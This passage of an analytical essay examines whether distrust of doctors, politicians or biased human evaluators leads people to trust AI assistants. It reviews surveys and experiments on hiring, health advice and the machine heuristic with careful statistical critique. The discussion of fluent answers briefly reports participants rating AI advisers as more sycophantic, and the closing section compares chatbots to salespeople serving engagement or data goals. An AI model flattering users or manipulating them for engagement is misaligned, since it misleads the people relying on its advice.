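Even the separate figures of 58 and 28 per cent don't show whether distrust of politicians goes with trust in chatbots. They do guarantee that some people trust only the chatbot. If everyone who trusts politicians also trusts chatbots, that still leaves 30 per cent of participants (58 − 28) who trust chatbots but not politicians. Deferred trust, however, requires people who don't trust politicians to be *more likely* to trust chatbots than people who do. Here are two invented groups of 100 people, both of which match the published percentages:

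| Invented group | Trust chatbots, among the 28 who trust politicians | Trust chatbots, among the 72 who don't | Total who trust chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting people trust chatbots more | 22 (79%) | 36 (50%) | 58 |
| Distrustful people trust chatbots more | 12 (43%) | 46 (64%) | 58 |

Only the lower row fits deferred trust. A general disposition to trust would produce the upper row, and the headline would be the same in either case. The organisation has published its data, so a researcher could fill in the real numbers.

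The same problem affects the finding that people trust chatbots but not the companies behind them. In the index, 55 per cent of participants trust chatbots and about 34 per cent trust AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project says that "the same people who trust AI systems deeply distrust AI companies", but up to 34 per cent of participants could trust both. The figures show only that at least about 21 per cent trust chatbots without trusting the companies, and some of those may have no strong view of the companies either way.

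The wording may have widened this gap. Participants judged chatbots on whether they would act in the participant's best interests, but judged companies on whether they would "do what is right", a broader standard because a firm could serve its customers well and still treat its workers badly. Cvetkovic and colleagues used the same wording for both, asking how much people trusted AI in general and the companies developing it, and found almost no gap. The two averages never differed by more than 0.19 on a seven-point scale, and in five of the twelve countries the companies scored slightly higher.

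### From countries to individuals

The negative correlation across 38 countries is compatible with the positive correlations within Germany and Singapore. The 38-country comparison uses two surveys with different participants, so it compares national averages rather than two answers from the same person.

Suppose three people in one country rate their trust in others at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and their trust in AI at 3, 4 and 5 respectively. In another country, three people rate their trust in others at 2, 3 and 4, and in AI at 5, 6 and 7. Within each country, whoever trusts people more also trusts AI more. But across the two countries the relationship is negative, because the first averages 7 for trust in people and 4 for trust in AI, while the second averages 3 and 6.

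Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages like these is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson published a famous example in 1950. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the US. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where most people could already read.

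Something about countries with little trust in people could still make their inhabitants trust AI more, and national income is an obvious candidate. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* reports that people in wealthier countries trust each other more. They also seem warier of AI. In the survey by Cvetkovic and colleagues, the two poorest countries, Brazil and South Africa, had average trust in AI of 4.55 and 4.45 out of 7, while the other ten all averaged 3.81 or less.

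A partial correlation estimates what would remain of the link between countries if they all had the same income. If *x* is trust in people, *y* is trust in AI and *z* is income, the formula is

*r*<sub>xy·z</sub> = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub> *r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²)).

Suppose income correlates at .5 with trust in people and at −.6 with trust in AI. Income alone would then produce a correlation of −.30 between the two kinds of trust, and the partial correlation controlling for income would be only −.07. The .5 and −.6 are invented but not extreme, and the reported Pearson and Spearman correlations don't control for income.

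Income could affect trust in AI for reasons unrelated to distrust. Where doctors and lawyers are scarce or expensive, people may value an assistant because they can't reach a professional, even if they would trust one. Age could also matter, because younger people may be keener on AI. In the twelve-country survey, the South African and Brazilian participants averaged 37 and 40 years old, while the averages elsewhere ranged from 44 to 52.

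Politics is another possible explanation. Across 47 countries, people in less democratic countries tend to trust AI more, even after adjusting for the countries' social make-up and AI literacy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in the Southeast Asian countries with the most optimism about AI also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people embrace AI to make up for untrustworthy institutions. The substitution hypothesis covers trust in both institutions and people, but the correlation of −0.346 concerns only trust in people.

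### Distrust in general and distrust of a particular adviser

General questions about trust can also miss distrust of a particular adviser. The exhausted patient, for example, trusts most people but not her doctor. That general trust might make her slightly more open to AI overall, but the bad appointment makes her much more open to it on medical questions.

The task also matters. Molina and Sundar found that people with a general tendency to distrust others trusted AI more, whereas the German and Singaporean surveys found the reverse. One difference is that Molina and Sundar asked about a machine doing a specific job, one in which humans are often accused of bias. The surveys asked about AI as a whole, which could bring to mind anything from a chatbot to a weapon.

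Ideally, then, a survey would cover both distrust and AI in the same domain. A health survey described in *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery* comes close. Respondents with less trust in the healthcare system and in official health recommendations used AI for health somewhat more, as deferred trust would predict. But the link wasn't statistically significant (β = −0.194, p = 0.200). If there were no link, a result at least this strong would still appear by chance in about one study in five. The result also concerns use of AI, which can rise without any increase in trust.

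Deferred trust is hard to study in the general public because most people trust doctors. In the same survey, 92.3 per cent of respondents trusted a physician's diagnosis of a serious illness, and 14.6 per cent trusted ChatGPT's. Global Dialogues participants also trusted family doctors more than chatbots. In a survey of 1,000 people with similar views, only about 77 would not trust a physician's diagnosis, and even fewer would have lost that trust recently enough for researchers to see what they did next. Researchers could instead recruit patients who have just changed doctors after a bad experience, or run experiments that make participants suspicious of a human adviser.

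## Does suspicion of a human decision-maker make people choose a machine?

In several experiments, people chose an algorithm or AI more often when the human alternative looked biased. The largest difference was 44 percentage points, between people who read that the human was biased in their favour and those who read that the human was biased against them. In another experiment, a faint hint of bias had no effect. Nearly all of this research is about who should judge an applicant, not whom to ask for advice.

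These experiments can show cause in a way surveys can't, because the researchers randomly choose which participants face the more suspect human. If the groups then choose differently, the reason is unlikely to be their income, age or how trusting they are in general.

### Choosing between an algorithm and a man or a woman

In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) expected women to be warier of a male evaluator than a female one when their job prospects were at stake. They ran three online experiments with 1,107 people in total in the United States. In the first, unemployed job seekers could win 50 cents if an evaluator thought them more likely than another participant to find a job within six months. They chose whether the evaluator would be an algorithm or a human research assistant, who was a man for some participants and a woman for others. In the second experiment,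 participants imagined applying for their dream job and made a similar choice.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose the algorithm over someone of their own gender | Chose the algorithm over someone of the other gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for job prospects | 76 women | 39% | 66% |
| Bonus for job prospects | 42 men | 60% | 71% |
| Imagined dream job | 164 women | 25% | 46% |
| Imagined dream job | 226 men | 26% | 36% |

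The differences among women were statistically significant, at 27 points (p = .020) and 21 points (p = .004). The differences among men were in the same direction but smaller and not significant (p = .482 and p = .098). These results don't show that only women respond this way. In the dream-job experiment, the women's shift was 11 points larger than the men's, but the standard error of that gap is nearly 10 points if the groups were of equal size. The results fit a general wariness of evaluators from the other group about as well as they fit a specific fear of sexism.

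These findings could also reflect favouritism. A woman might choose the algorithm because she expects a man to mark her down, or reject it because she expects another woman to be generous. Only the first is distrust. Separating the two would have required a third group of participants who didn't know the evaluator's gender.

The researchers disclose that they added 200 people to the dream-job study after the planned sample showed no significant difference. In that sample, 44 per cent of women chose the algorithm over a man and 31 per cent chose it over a woman (p = .136). Adding participants after seeing a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely. However, many of the women excluded from the original sample had correctly recalled the evaluator's gender and had forgotten only what the company said about its hiring system. With those women included, the difference was 47 to 27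 per cent before the extra recruitment (p = .005), so the finding doesn't depend on the new participants.

### Does the algorithm seem more objective?

Pethig and Kroenung's third experiment looked at why women might make this choice. In it, 288 women imagined applying for an internal promotion and marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). They preferred the human on average in both conditions, but less strongly when the human was a male manager (3.52) than when the manager was a woman (3.02, p = .0498).

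The women then rated, from 1 to 11, how objective they expected each evaluator to be. The researchers subtracted the human's score from the algorithm's and called the result relative algorithmic objectivity. It averaged 0.60 when the human was a man and −0.27 when the human was a woman, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .061).

A mediation analysis estimated how much of the effect of the manager's gender on preference passed through perceived objectivity. Facing a male rather than a female manager raised relative objectivity by 0.868 points, and each extra point was associated with a preference 0.328 points closer to the algorithm. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.284, a little over half of the total difference of 0.50.

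This estimate is very uncertain. The researchers report a 94 per cent confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.573, which only just excludes zero. The usual 95 per cent interval would be slightly wider and would probably include zero. Random assignment also supports a causal claim only for the first step, because the researchers varied the manager's gender but not how objective the algorithm seemed. The women rated objectivity after stating their preference, so some may have rated the algorithm highly to justify that preference.

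Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether the women thought better of the algorithm. Suppose a woman always rates the algorithm 8 for objectivity, but rates a female manager 8.3 and a male manager 7.4. The algorithm's relative objectivity rises from −0.3 with the female manager to 0.6 with the male manager, close to the real averages. She would then have a stronger relative preference for the algorithm without trusting it more. The researchers collected the two ratings separately and published their data, so someone could check which ratings changed.

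### When people know that the human is biased

People can believe that a machine is fairer and still not want it to judge them. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to compare a company where an experienced manager chose whom to hire with one where an AI did. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.18. Yet 76.7 per cent wanted the human to decide on their own application. On average, participants thought the human gave them a better chance, and one objected that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". They may have cared more about getting the job than about a fair contest.

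In a second study, the researchers told 369 people that the human decision-maker favoured certain kinds of people. Participants learned that they belonged to the favoured group, that they didn't, or that they couldn't know. They then chose whether this human or an AI should make decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and a loan. They chose the AI 37 per cent of the time when the human was biased in their favour, 63 per cent when they didn't know whether the bias favoured them, and 81 per cent when the human was biased against them.

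The 63 per cent figure is the most informative of these. People who know that an official is biased against them have a selfish reason to avoid him, whatever they think of AI. That reason disappears when the bias could either help or hurt them, yet most people still chose the AI. They may have valued impartiality for its own sake or just disliked the gamble.

However, the researchers' scenarios described the AI as having no preference for demographic characteristics, so participants didn't need any trust in AI of their own. The exhausted patient has no such assurance about her assistant.

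Claudy and colleagues' third study comes closer to her situation because it made no such promise. The 318 participants imagined being a retail manager applying for a new job. Some read that people in their industry highly respected them, and others that people looked down on them. They then chose whether a human manager or an AI would interview them and make the decision. Of those told they were respected, 19.3 per cent chose the AI, compared with 41.4 per cent of those told they were looked down on, which is still a minority.

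Participants who had read that others looked down on them saw the interviewer differently, but they were also more inclined to think that the other candidates were better qualified (3.20 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.20). Some may have chosen the AI because they felt like weak candidates and dreaded an awkward conversation, not because they expected prejudice.

### When a hint of bias makes no difference

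Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested the same idea with real money and found no effect. The 212 participants, nearly all students, first said which of two paintings they preferred. Most then earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence-test puzzle. Each participant chose whether a human third party or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens between pairs of participants. The algorithm followed patterns in what 506 people in an earlier survey had considered fair.

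For some participants, everyone involved could see which painting the others had chosen. Psychologists have long used trivial preferences like this to create a sense of group membership, which can be enough to make people favour their own group. A participant could therefore suspect that a human decision-maker who had chosen the same painting as her partner would favour her partner.

Participants chose the algorithm about as often when the painting choices were secret (63.25 per cent of the time) as when they were visible (63.89 per cent, p = .824). Even when the human shared only the partner's taste, they chose the algorithm 64.63 per cent of the time. A short measure of how trusting participants were didn't predict their choices either. Those who thought it hard for humans to be unbiased chose the algorithm somewhat more often, but this link was only marginally significant.

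The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, such as a shift of five percentage points, because the standard errors in the paper's regressions imply a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. It would probably have detected a shift as large as the 21 to 44 points in the other experiments. The cue was also weak by design, and suspicion may need a believable reason before it changes what people choose. The human decision-makers received the same payment whatever they decided, and few people have lost money because of someone's taste in paintings, whereas many women have experienced or heard of discrimination by men at work.

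### Applying for jobs

Experiments on job applications measure whether people apply at all, which is a more consequential choice. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real web developer job in late 2021 and early 2022 and invited all 726 people who expressed interest to an online interview. They told some applicants that AI would evaluate their answers and others that a hiring team would.

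With a human team, 51.6 per cent of the women and 60.4 per cent of the men completed the interview. With AI, the women's rate rose by about 18 points and the men's fell by about 13. The experiment included fewer than 200 women, so the true increase for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 34 points.

Expected bias is a likely reason. In a separate survey of 129 tech workers, women were more likely than men to expect a human evaluator to be more biased against them than an AI would be. But the field experiment varied who would judge the applicants, not how trustworthy the human judges seemed. The women who finished the interview might have done so for another reason, such as finding it less stressful to write for a machine.

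Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, found the opposite response among women. They asked 1,191 people in the United Kingdom to write a short application, which both a human employer and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, would score. Participants then chose between a guaranteed £4 and applying, which paid £16 if their application ranked first out of four and nothing otherwise. When GPT-4o did the scoring alone, 28.81 per cent of women applied, compared with 33.39 per cent when a human did. The share of men who applied also fell, from 33.11 to 29.95 per cent.

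This experiment tested for suspicion by letting evaluators see the applicants' gender in only half of the sample. If women feared a prejudiced employer, hiding their gender should have made them more willing to apply to a human. The researchers found no significant difference for women or men under any kind of evaluation, though their estimates for women do not rule out effects of several percentage points.

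The difference in settings may explain the conflict. Women make up about a quarter of technology workers in the United States, and many expect bias there. In the British experiment, human employers earned more if the applicant they ranked highest had done well on an arithmetic task, so being sexist would lose them money. The applicants knew about this incentive. With little reason to suspect the human, the women may have doubted only the machine.

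### Does the AI itself look better?

These experiments all measured choices, preferences or applications, which can change without anyone thinking better of AI. A survey experiment by Stoeckel, Lyons and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether trust in AI rises, because participants judged AI separately. According to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* (2026), the researchers asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they would be to face discrimination in public-sector hiring. Half answered about human recruiters first and then about AI, and the other half answered in the opposite order.

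People who had just thought about human recruiters were less worried about discrimination by AI. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people who first thought about AI became more critical of human recruiters. Since the order was random, the comparison with humans must have changed how people rated AI, even though they had learned nothing new about it.

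This is the most direct experimental support here for the middle step of deferred trust, but it may be weak. The announcements give the direction of the effect but not its size. With 11,000 people, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant but too small to notice in daily life. The effect may also come from the way people answer questionnaires. Someone who has just rated the risk from human recruiters 7 out of 10 might give AI a 5 to show that it is less bad, when she would have given it a 6 if asked about AI first. It isn't clear that she would still feel differently about AI the next day.

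### Was the machine the better choice?

People who avoid a biased human don't necessarily get a fairer decision. Pethig and Kroenung mention a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after it penalised CVs containing the word "women's". They also describe an algorithm from Austria's public employment service that predicted lower chances of finding work for women than for men with the same characteristics. They based the questionnaire in their bonus experiment on that service's questions. If their algorithm had worked like the Austrian one, a woman who chose it to escape a man's prejudice could have lost her bonus to a man with an identical record. But they evaluated nobody and paid everyone the bonus, so the experiment can't show whose choice would have got them a fairer decision.

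Other results suggest that a machine can be the better choice, sometimes for people who avoid it. When Avery and colleagues had technology professionals score the web developers' applications, women received substantially lower scores than men when the applicants' names were visible but not when they were hidden, so suspicion of human evaluators was reasonable there. In the British experiment, women who disliked competition received the strongest evaluations of any group from GPT-4o, yet AI scoring put them off applying. A machine can also help applicants for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. AI-led interviews resulted in 12 per cent more job offers, although humans made all the hiring decisions.

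### Being judged and asking for advice

An applicant already knows her own qualifications and wants them assessed without prejudice, so an impartial machine may be enough for her. A patient doesn't know what is wrong with her, so an unbiased assistant without medical knowledge would be useless to her. She can also ignore the assistant's advice, which an applicant can't do with a rejection. These differences make it hard to predict whether suspicion of people affects the choice of an adviser more or less than the choice of a decision-maker.

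Applicants in these experiments had reason to fear prejudice, but someone choosing a financial adviser may worry more that the adviser will profit at their expense. *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025) calls the strong dislike of such violations of trust "betrayal aversion" and suggests that people might seek expert advice more often if an algorithm replaced the human expert. A saver who fears fraud might therefore welcome an automated adviser, or might be just as suspicious of the company that built it.

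Most of the experiments also forced people to choose between one human and one machine, but the patient can ask an assistant and then see another doctor. If she distrusts her doctor, she might rely on the assistant instead of him, or use it to prepare better questions for the next doctor. In an experiment with only two options, both would count as choosing the machine.

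## Why would distrust of people lead someone to an AI assistant?

Distrust of people could make an AI assistant more attractive in several ways, but researchers have tested most of them only indirectly. Someone who has lost faith in an adviser may believe that machines are more accurate, or that a program has no reason to deceive her. An ordinary AI answer may look good next to an adviser's careless one, and polished writing may make her less critical. But many people who trust their doctors and teachers also ask AI, because it is quick, cheap and private. In US surveys about health, speed is the most common of these reasons. In one survey, about a fifth of recent users gave as a reason that a healthcare provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past, which is close to distrust.

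### Trust transfer

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas invoke trust transfer theory, in which trust spreads because a person sees a connection between someone she trusts and something new. With AI, the trusted person can be a doctor. In interviews for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, patients trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with their physicians and less when it contradicted them. A patient who distrusts her doctor can't check a chatbot against what he says, and she might even trust the chatbot less for agreeing with him.

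Distrust can also spread from one party to another connected with it. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* reports a randomised survey experiment in which people who read that a doctor used AI to help make diagnoses trusted the doctor less, both as a person and as a professional. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly refused to use AI. Distrust of AI therefore reduced trust in the doctor, whereas deferred trust requires distrust of one party to increase trust in another.

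A simple equation, which is an illustration and not part of the theory, makes the difference clear:

change in trust in the assistant = *w* × change in trust in the doctor,

where *w* is the strength of the connection between them, from 0 to 1. Suppose the exhausted patient's trust in her doctor falls by five points. If *w* is 0.2, her trust in the assistant falls by one point. If she sees no connection, *w* is 0 and her trust in the assistant doesn't change. For it to rise, *w* would have to be negative.

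Distrust of one party can increase trust in its opponent. People who distrust a company, for example, may trust a whistleblower more because he exposed it. But an AI assistant isn't an opponent of medicine, and what it can tell a patient about her thyroid comes largely from what doctors and researchers have written. If she distrusts the whole medical profession, she therefore has some reason to distrust the assistant too. If she distrusts only one doctor, she has a reason to look elsewhere but still needs a separate reason to trust what she finds.

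### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic could explain why distrust of people leads someone to an AI assistant. When a person notices a sign that she is dealing with a machine, such as a robot icon or the word "AI", she applies her general beliefs about machines to its answer instead of judging the answer on its merits. If she believes that machines are accurate and unbiased, she has a reason to prefer one to a person she considers careless or prejudiced.

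However, some of people's general beliefs about machines are unflattering. *Machine heuristic* (2024) reports three surveys of 1,129 people in total and presents a seven-question scale for measuring how strongly someone relies on this shortcut. It also identifies six sets of words that people use to describe machines, labelled expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. A patient who thinks her doctor ignored what was unusual about her case might expect a machine to be even worse if she sees machines as rigid.

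In the best-known experiment on the shortcut, reported in *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people booked a flight with the help of either a human or a machine chat agent, which then asked for their credit card number. People were more willing to give it to the machine. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* adds that this preference was much stronger among people who believed machines are superior, and that the type of agent made no difference to people who didn't.

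That pattern fits the theory well, but keeping a card number safe is a different skill from giving good advice. The researchers also measured participants' beliefs about machines, not their distrust of people. Molina and Sundar's study, described earlier, did connect distrust of people with beliefs about machines, but it looked at content moderation, which doesn't involve giving advice.

Labelling health information as AI-generated seems to lower trust in it. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information from human professionals and a language model, labelling some of it as human and some as AI regardless of its real source. Participants trusted information more when it was labelled as coming from a human professional. If most of them had been using the machine heuristic, the AI label should have raised their trust.

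But a minority could respond in the opposite way without reversing the average. Researchers could look for that minority by showing people identical advice, changing only the label, and checking whether the "AI" label raises trust among those who distrust doctors. The quality of the writing couldn't explain the result, since the wording would be the same.

The machine heuristic also can't easily explain why people trust some machines more than others. In the survey for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, average trust in sources of health information was 3.82 for physicians, 3.66 for AI chatbots and 3.26 for search engines. Chatbots and search engines are both machines, so the difference between them must come from something else. Respondents may have been thinking of the unreliable websites that a search turns up, or may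 have liked getting a direct answer from a chatbot.

### An adviser with nothing to gain

Some people doubt an adviser's motives but not his ability. A man whose dentist recommends an expensive crown may suspect that a filling would do and that the dentist wants the money. An AI assistant earns nothing from either treatment, so if it also recommends the crown, he has one less reason to doubt the recommendation.

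This reasoning is more reasonable than the machine heuristic because it depends on a real difference in what the two advisers stand to gain. But an adviser with no motive to deceive can still be wrong. The assistant has never examined the man's tooth, and its answer is based only on what he has told it.

The evidence that people think this way is mostly about decisions rather than advice. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Li in which people thought that algorithms' decisions were less influenced by bad intentions or self-interest than humans' decisions were. Pethig and Kroenung's measure of relative algorithmic objectivity is similar, but an evaluator can lack objectivity because of carelessness as well as self-interest.

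To separate this explanation from the machine heuristic, researchers could give each participant either an honest human adviser who is often wrong or an expert who earns a commission on what he recommends. If people turn to AI because they think it has nothing to gain, the expert on commission should lead more of them to it than the honest adviser does. The honest adviser should have at least as strong an effect if people turn to AI because they think machines are more accurate. The researchers could then tell some participants that the assistant's maker also earns a commission. That should remove most of the AI's appeal for people who care about motives, but much less of it for people who care about accuracy.

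### Looking good by comparison

The patient's opinion of an assistant could also rise because her doctor set a low standard. Suppose the assistant asks her three sensible questions about her symptoms. Before the appointment, she might have rated it 5 out of 10. After seeing a doctor who asked her nothing, she gives it a 7. This could happen even if she has no beliefs about machines or their motives.

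The European survey on discrimination in hiring offers some support, because people worried less about AI if they had just thought about human recruiters. The contrast may be especially strong for someone who feels ignored, since an assistant will answer as many questions as they want to ask. Sun and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues in which AI could make people feel heard, though less so when the response was labelled as AI-generated.

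If contrast is the explanation, it should help any adviser who does better than the first one, including a nurse, a pharmacist or another doctor. Researchers could therefore ask patients to rate both an AI assistant and an unfamiliar doctor soon after a bad appointment, and compare the ratings with ones from before it. The possible results point to different explanations:

| Rating of the assistant | Rating of the unfamiliar doctor | Likely explanation |
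|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Contrast with the first doctor |
| Rises | Stays the same or falls | A belief about machines or their motives |
| Falls | Falls | Suspicion that spreads to everyone |
| Stays the same | Falls | Relative preference for the assistant |

Asking the same patients again a month later could also distinguish a contrast effect from a belief that machines are more accurate. The contrast effect should fade as patients forget the appointment, while the belief might last for years.

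### Fluent answers

People judge advice partly by how it sounds. A human adviser who doesn't know the subject well may hesitate, give vague answers or contradict himself, and an alert listener takes that as a warning. An AI assistant can give a wrong answer in the same clear, confident prose as a right one, so readers who depend on signs of uncertainty get no warning. This is why Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas worry that fluency weakens epistemic vigilance.

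Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that the text itself matters. Participants trusted information from the language model more than information from human professionals, even though they trusted the "AI" label less than the "human" one. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings. Participants may have trusted the AI's text more because it was fluent, but it could also have been better organised or more complete.

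The same difficulty arises with conversations. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a charitable donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. But the AI advisers also gave more facts and more often justified their recommendations, which should impress a vigilant listener. Participants also rated the AI advisers as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with them, so they were still noticing faults.

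This higher trust also didn't change what people did, as donations were similar whether participants had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. The experiment is therefore evidence that conversations with an AI can lead to more trust than conversations with a person, but not that this trust leads to greater reliance.

A survey of 297 people by Yun and Bickmore (2025) gives mixed evidence about vigilance outside the laboratory. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, about a fifth cross-checked what they read and about half followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. People may have checked less because chatbots made them less vigilant, or because they saw no point in checking advice they weren't going to follow.

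Fluency can affect someone only after she has read an answer, so it could explain why she returns to an assistant but not why she first opened it. It should also affect trusting people, not only distrustful ones. A researcher could test whether fluency lowers vigilance by planting errors in an assistant's answers and rewriting a copy in clumsy prose with the same facts and errors. If it does, readers of the clumsy version should catch more of the errors. If the machine heuristic lowers vigilance instead, style should matter much less, because both versions come from a machine.

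### Fear of being judged

A student can trust her teacher completely and still be too embarrassed to ask him a question. Embarrassment helps explain the gap between trust and reliance in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, the January 2026 interview study mentioned earlier. The researchers asked eight computer science graduate students to compare short human and AI explanations of topics in electrical engineering. Some explanations contained deliberate errors, and the researchers sometimes hid or swapped the source labels.

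The students trusted teaching assistants because they had taught the subject before and knew where people struggle. But the students avoided asking them for help because they feared seeming incompetent. "I don't want to bother them," one said. Another, who said he used AI "way more than I probably should," knew that it makes mistakes but liked being able to check its answers without anyone judging him.

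This is almost the reverse of deferred trust, because the students' trust stayed with people. The researchers conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, whereas reliance depends on how easy and comfortable it is to ask. Eight volunteers are enough to show that trust and reliance can differ, but not how often they do. The evidence of reliance is also self-reported, and the students valued AI for being available at night, so it is hard to say how much of their use was due to embarrassment.

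Fear of judgement could loosely count as distrust, because the student expects something unpleasant from the teacher. But she can fear judgement without thinking he is incompetent, biased or ill-intentioned. She may expect a correct and kind answer and still be embarrassed that she needed it.

If embarrassment leads people to use AI without making them trust it, shy people shouldn't trust AI more than other people do. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Among 152 students at schools in Shanghai, social anxiety was almost unrelated to trust in chatbots (*r* = −.035). Among those older than about sixteen and a half, the more anxious students trusted chatbots less. In follow-up interviews, however, some introverted students said they found chatbots easier to talk to than people. The survey didn't measure use, so it doesn't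 show whether anxious students used chatbots more often.

Letting students ask the teacher questions anonymously would show whether they turned to an AI out of embarrassment or distrust. Embarrassed students should go back to the teacher once he can't tell who is asking, while those who thought he was incompetent or biased would have no reason to.

### Speed, cost and access

Americans gave their reasons for using AI for health in three large surveys. KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and asked the 32 per cent who had used AI this way in the past year why they did so. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 34 per cent of whom had ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) covers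 a late-2025 Gallup survey of 5,660 adults.

The table shows the percentage of users for each reason. Pew published its figures as percentages of all adults, so they are divided here by the 34 per cent of adults who were users. A dash means the survey's published results have no comparable figure.

| Reason | KFF ("major reason") | Kikuchi and colleagues (any use for this reason) | West Health (use in past 30 days) |
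|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | 65% | 82% | 71% |
| Privacy or embarrassment | 36% | 53% | 18% |
| Saving money | 19% | 65% | 27% |
| No provider or appointment available | 18% | — | 16% |
| Felt dismissed or ignored by a provider | — | — | 21% |

Speed ranks first in all three surveys. The other rows differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. For example, KFF asked about being unable to afford a provider, whereas Pew asked about getting information "at little to no cost", which also appeals to people who can afford a doctor. Similarly, 18 per cent in West Health's survey said they were "too embarrassed to talk to a person", a stronger statement than KFF's about feeling more comfortable looking things up privately.

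Access to care matters most to people who are young or poor. In KFF's poll, 38 per cent of users under 30 said a major reason they used AI was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6 per cent of users aged 50 and over. West Health reports that 32 per cent of people earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 per cent of those earning at least $180,000.

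But difficulty paying for care doesn't explain who uses AI most. In the Pew survey, 48 per cent of upper-income people used chatbots for health, compared with 28 per cent of lower-income people. Wealthier people may be more used to the technology, since they are more likely to use chatbots in general.

A health system could test how much speed and cost matter by offering some patients free same-day appointments. Those who had turned to AI because of waits or fees should use it less. Patients who distrust doctors would have little interest in the appointments, so their use of AI should change little.

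### How often is distrust of doctors a reason?

None of the surveys asked directly whether people used AI because they distrusted doctors. The closest figure is the 21 per cent of recent users in the West Health survey who said that a provider had dismissed or ignored them. This could overestimate distrust, because someone who felt dismissed by a doctor years ago may trust her current one. It could also underestimate it, because the survey had no answer option for people who thought their doctor was incompetent or too interested in money.

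For most of the 21 per cent, feeling dismissed was probably not the only reason. Respondents could choose any number of twelve reasons, and the percentages add up to 483, so the average user chose nearly five. Feeling dismissed made up about 4 per cent of all the reasons given. That share doesn't measure how much it mattered to the people who chose it, since one bad experience may matter more than several minor conveniences. But distrust of doctors probably plays some part for about a fifth of recent users and is the main reason for considerably fewer.

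KFF's results fit with this. Only 18 per cent of users gave as a major reason for using AI that its information seemed as reliable as a provider's, and even they may not think poorly of doctors. Most users also continue to see doctors. In KFF's poll, 58 per cent of those who asked AI about their physical health followed up with a provider. In the West Health survey, 84 per cent of recent users still saw one, although 14 per cent skipped a visit because of the AI's answers.

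Many people use AI for health information without trusting it much. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 33 per cent of the recent users in the Gallup survey trusted the information they got, 34 per cent distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4 per cent strongly trusted its accuracy. At least a third of these users must therefore have some reason other than trust for consulting AI.

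Deferred trust could still occur among a minority of the people in these surveys. To find out whether feeling dismissed by a doctor makes people more likely to use AI, researchers would also have to ask non-users whether they had felt dismissed. If 21 per cent of them had, the experience would have no apparent connection with using AI.

### The people behind the assistant

A patient who distrusts her doctor because he has interests besides her health has a similar reason to distrust the company that made her assistant. The surveys described earlier suggest that many people, but not all, extend their distrust to the company, although more Global Dialogues participants trusted chatbots than trusted AI companies.

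One reason the patient's distrust might not extend to the people who make the assistant is that she has never met them, whereas she watched her doctor lose interest in her. The company also has no obvious stake in whether her thyroid is underactive. It may want her to keep using its product, but that doesn't give it a reason to mislead her about a blood test.

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) takes a harsher view, comparing a chatbot to a skilled salesperson whose polite and attentive manner wins the customer's trust while serving someone else's goals, such as collecting data or keeping people engaged. The comparison seems most convincing when a company's income depends on what the user does next, such as buying something or continuing to chat. It is less convincing for a question about thyroid hormones, where a good answer probably serves the company's interests as well as the patient's.

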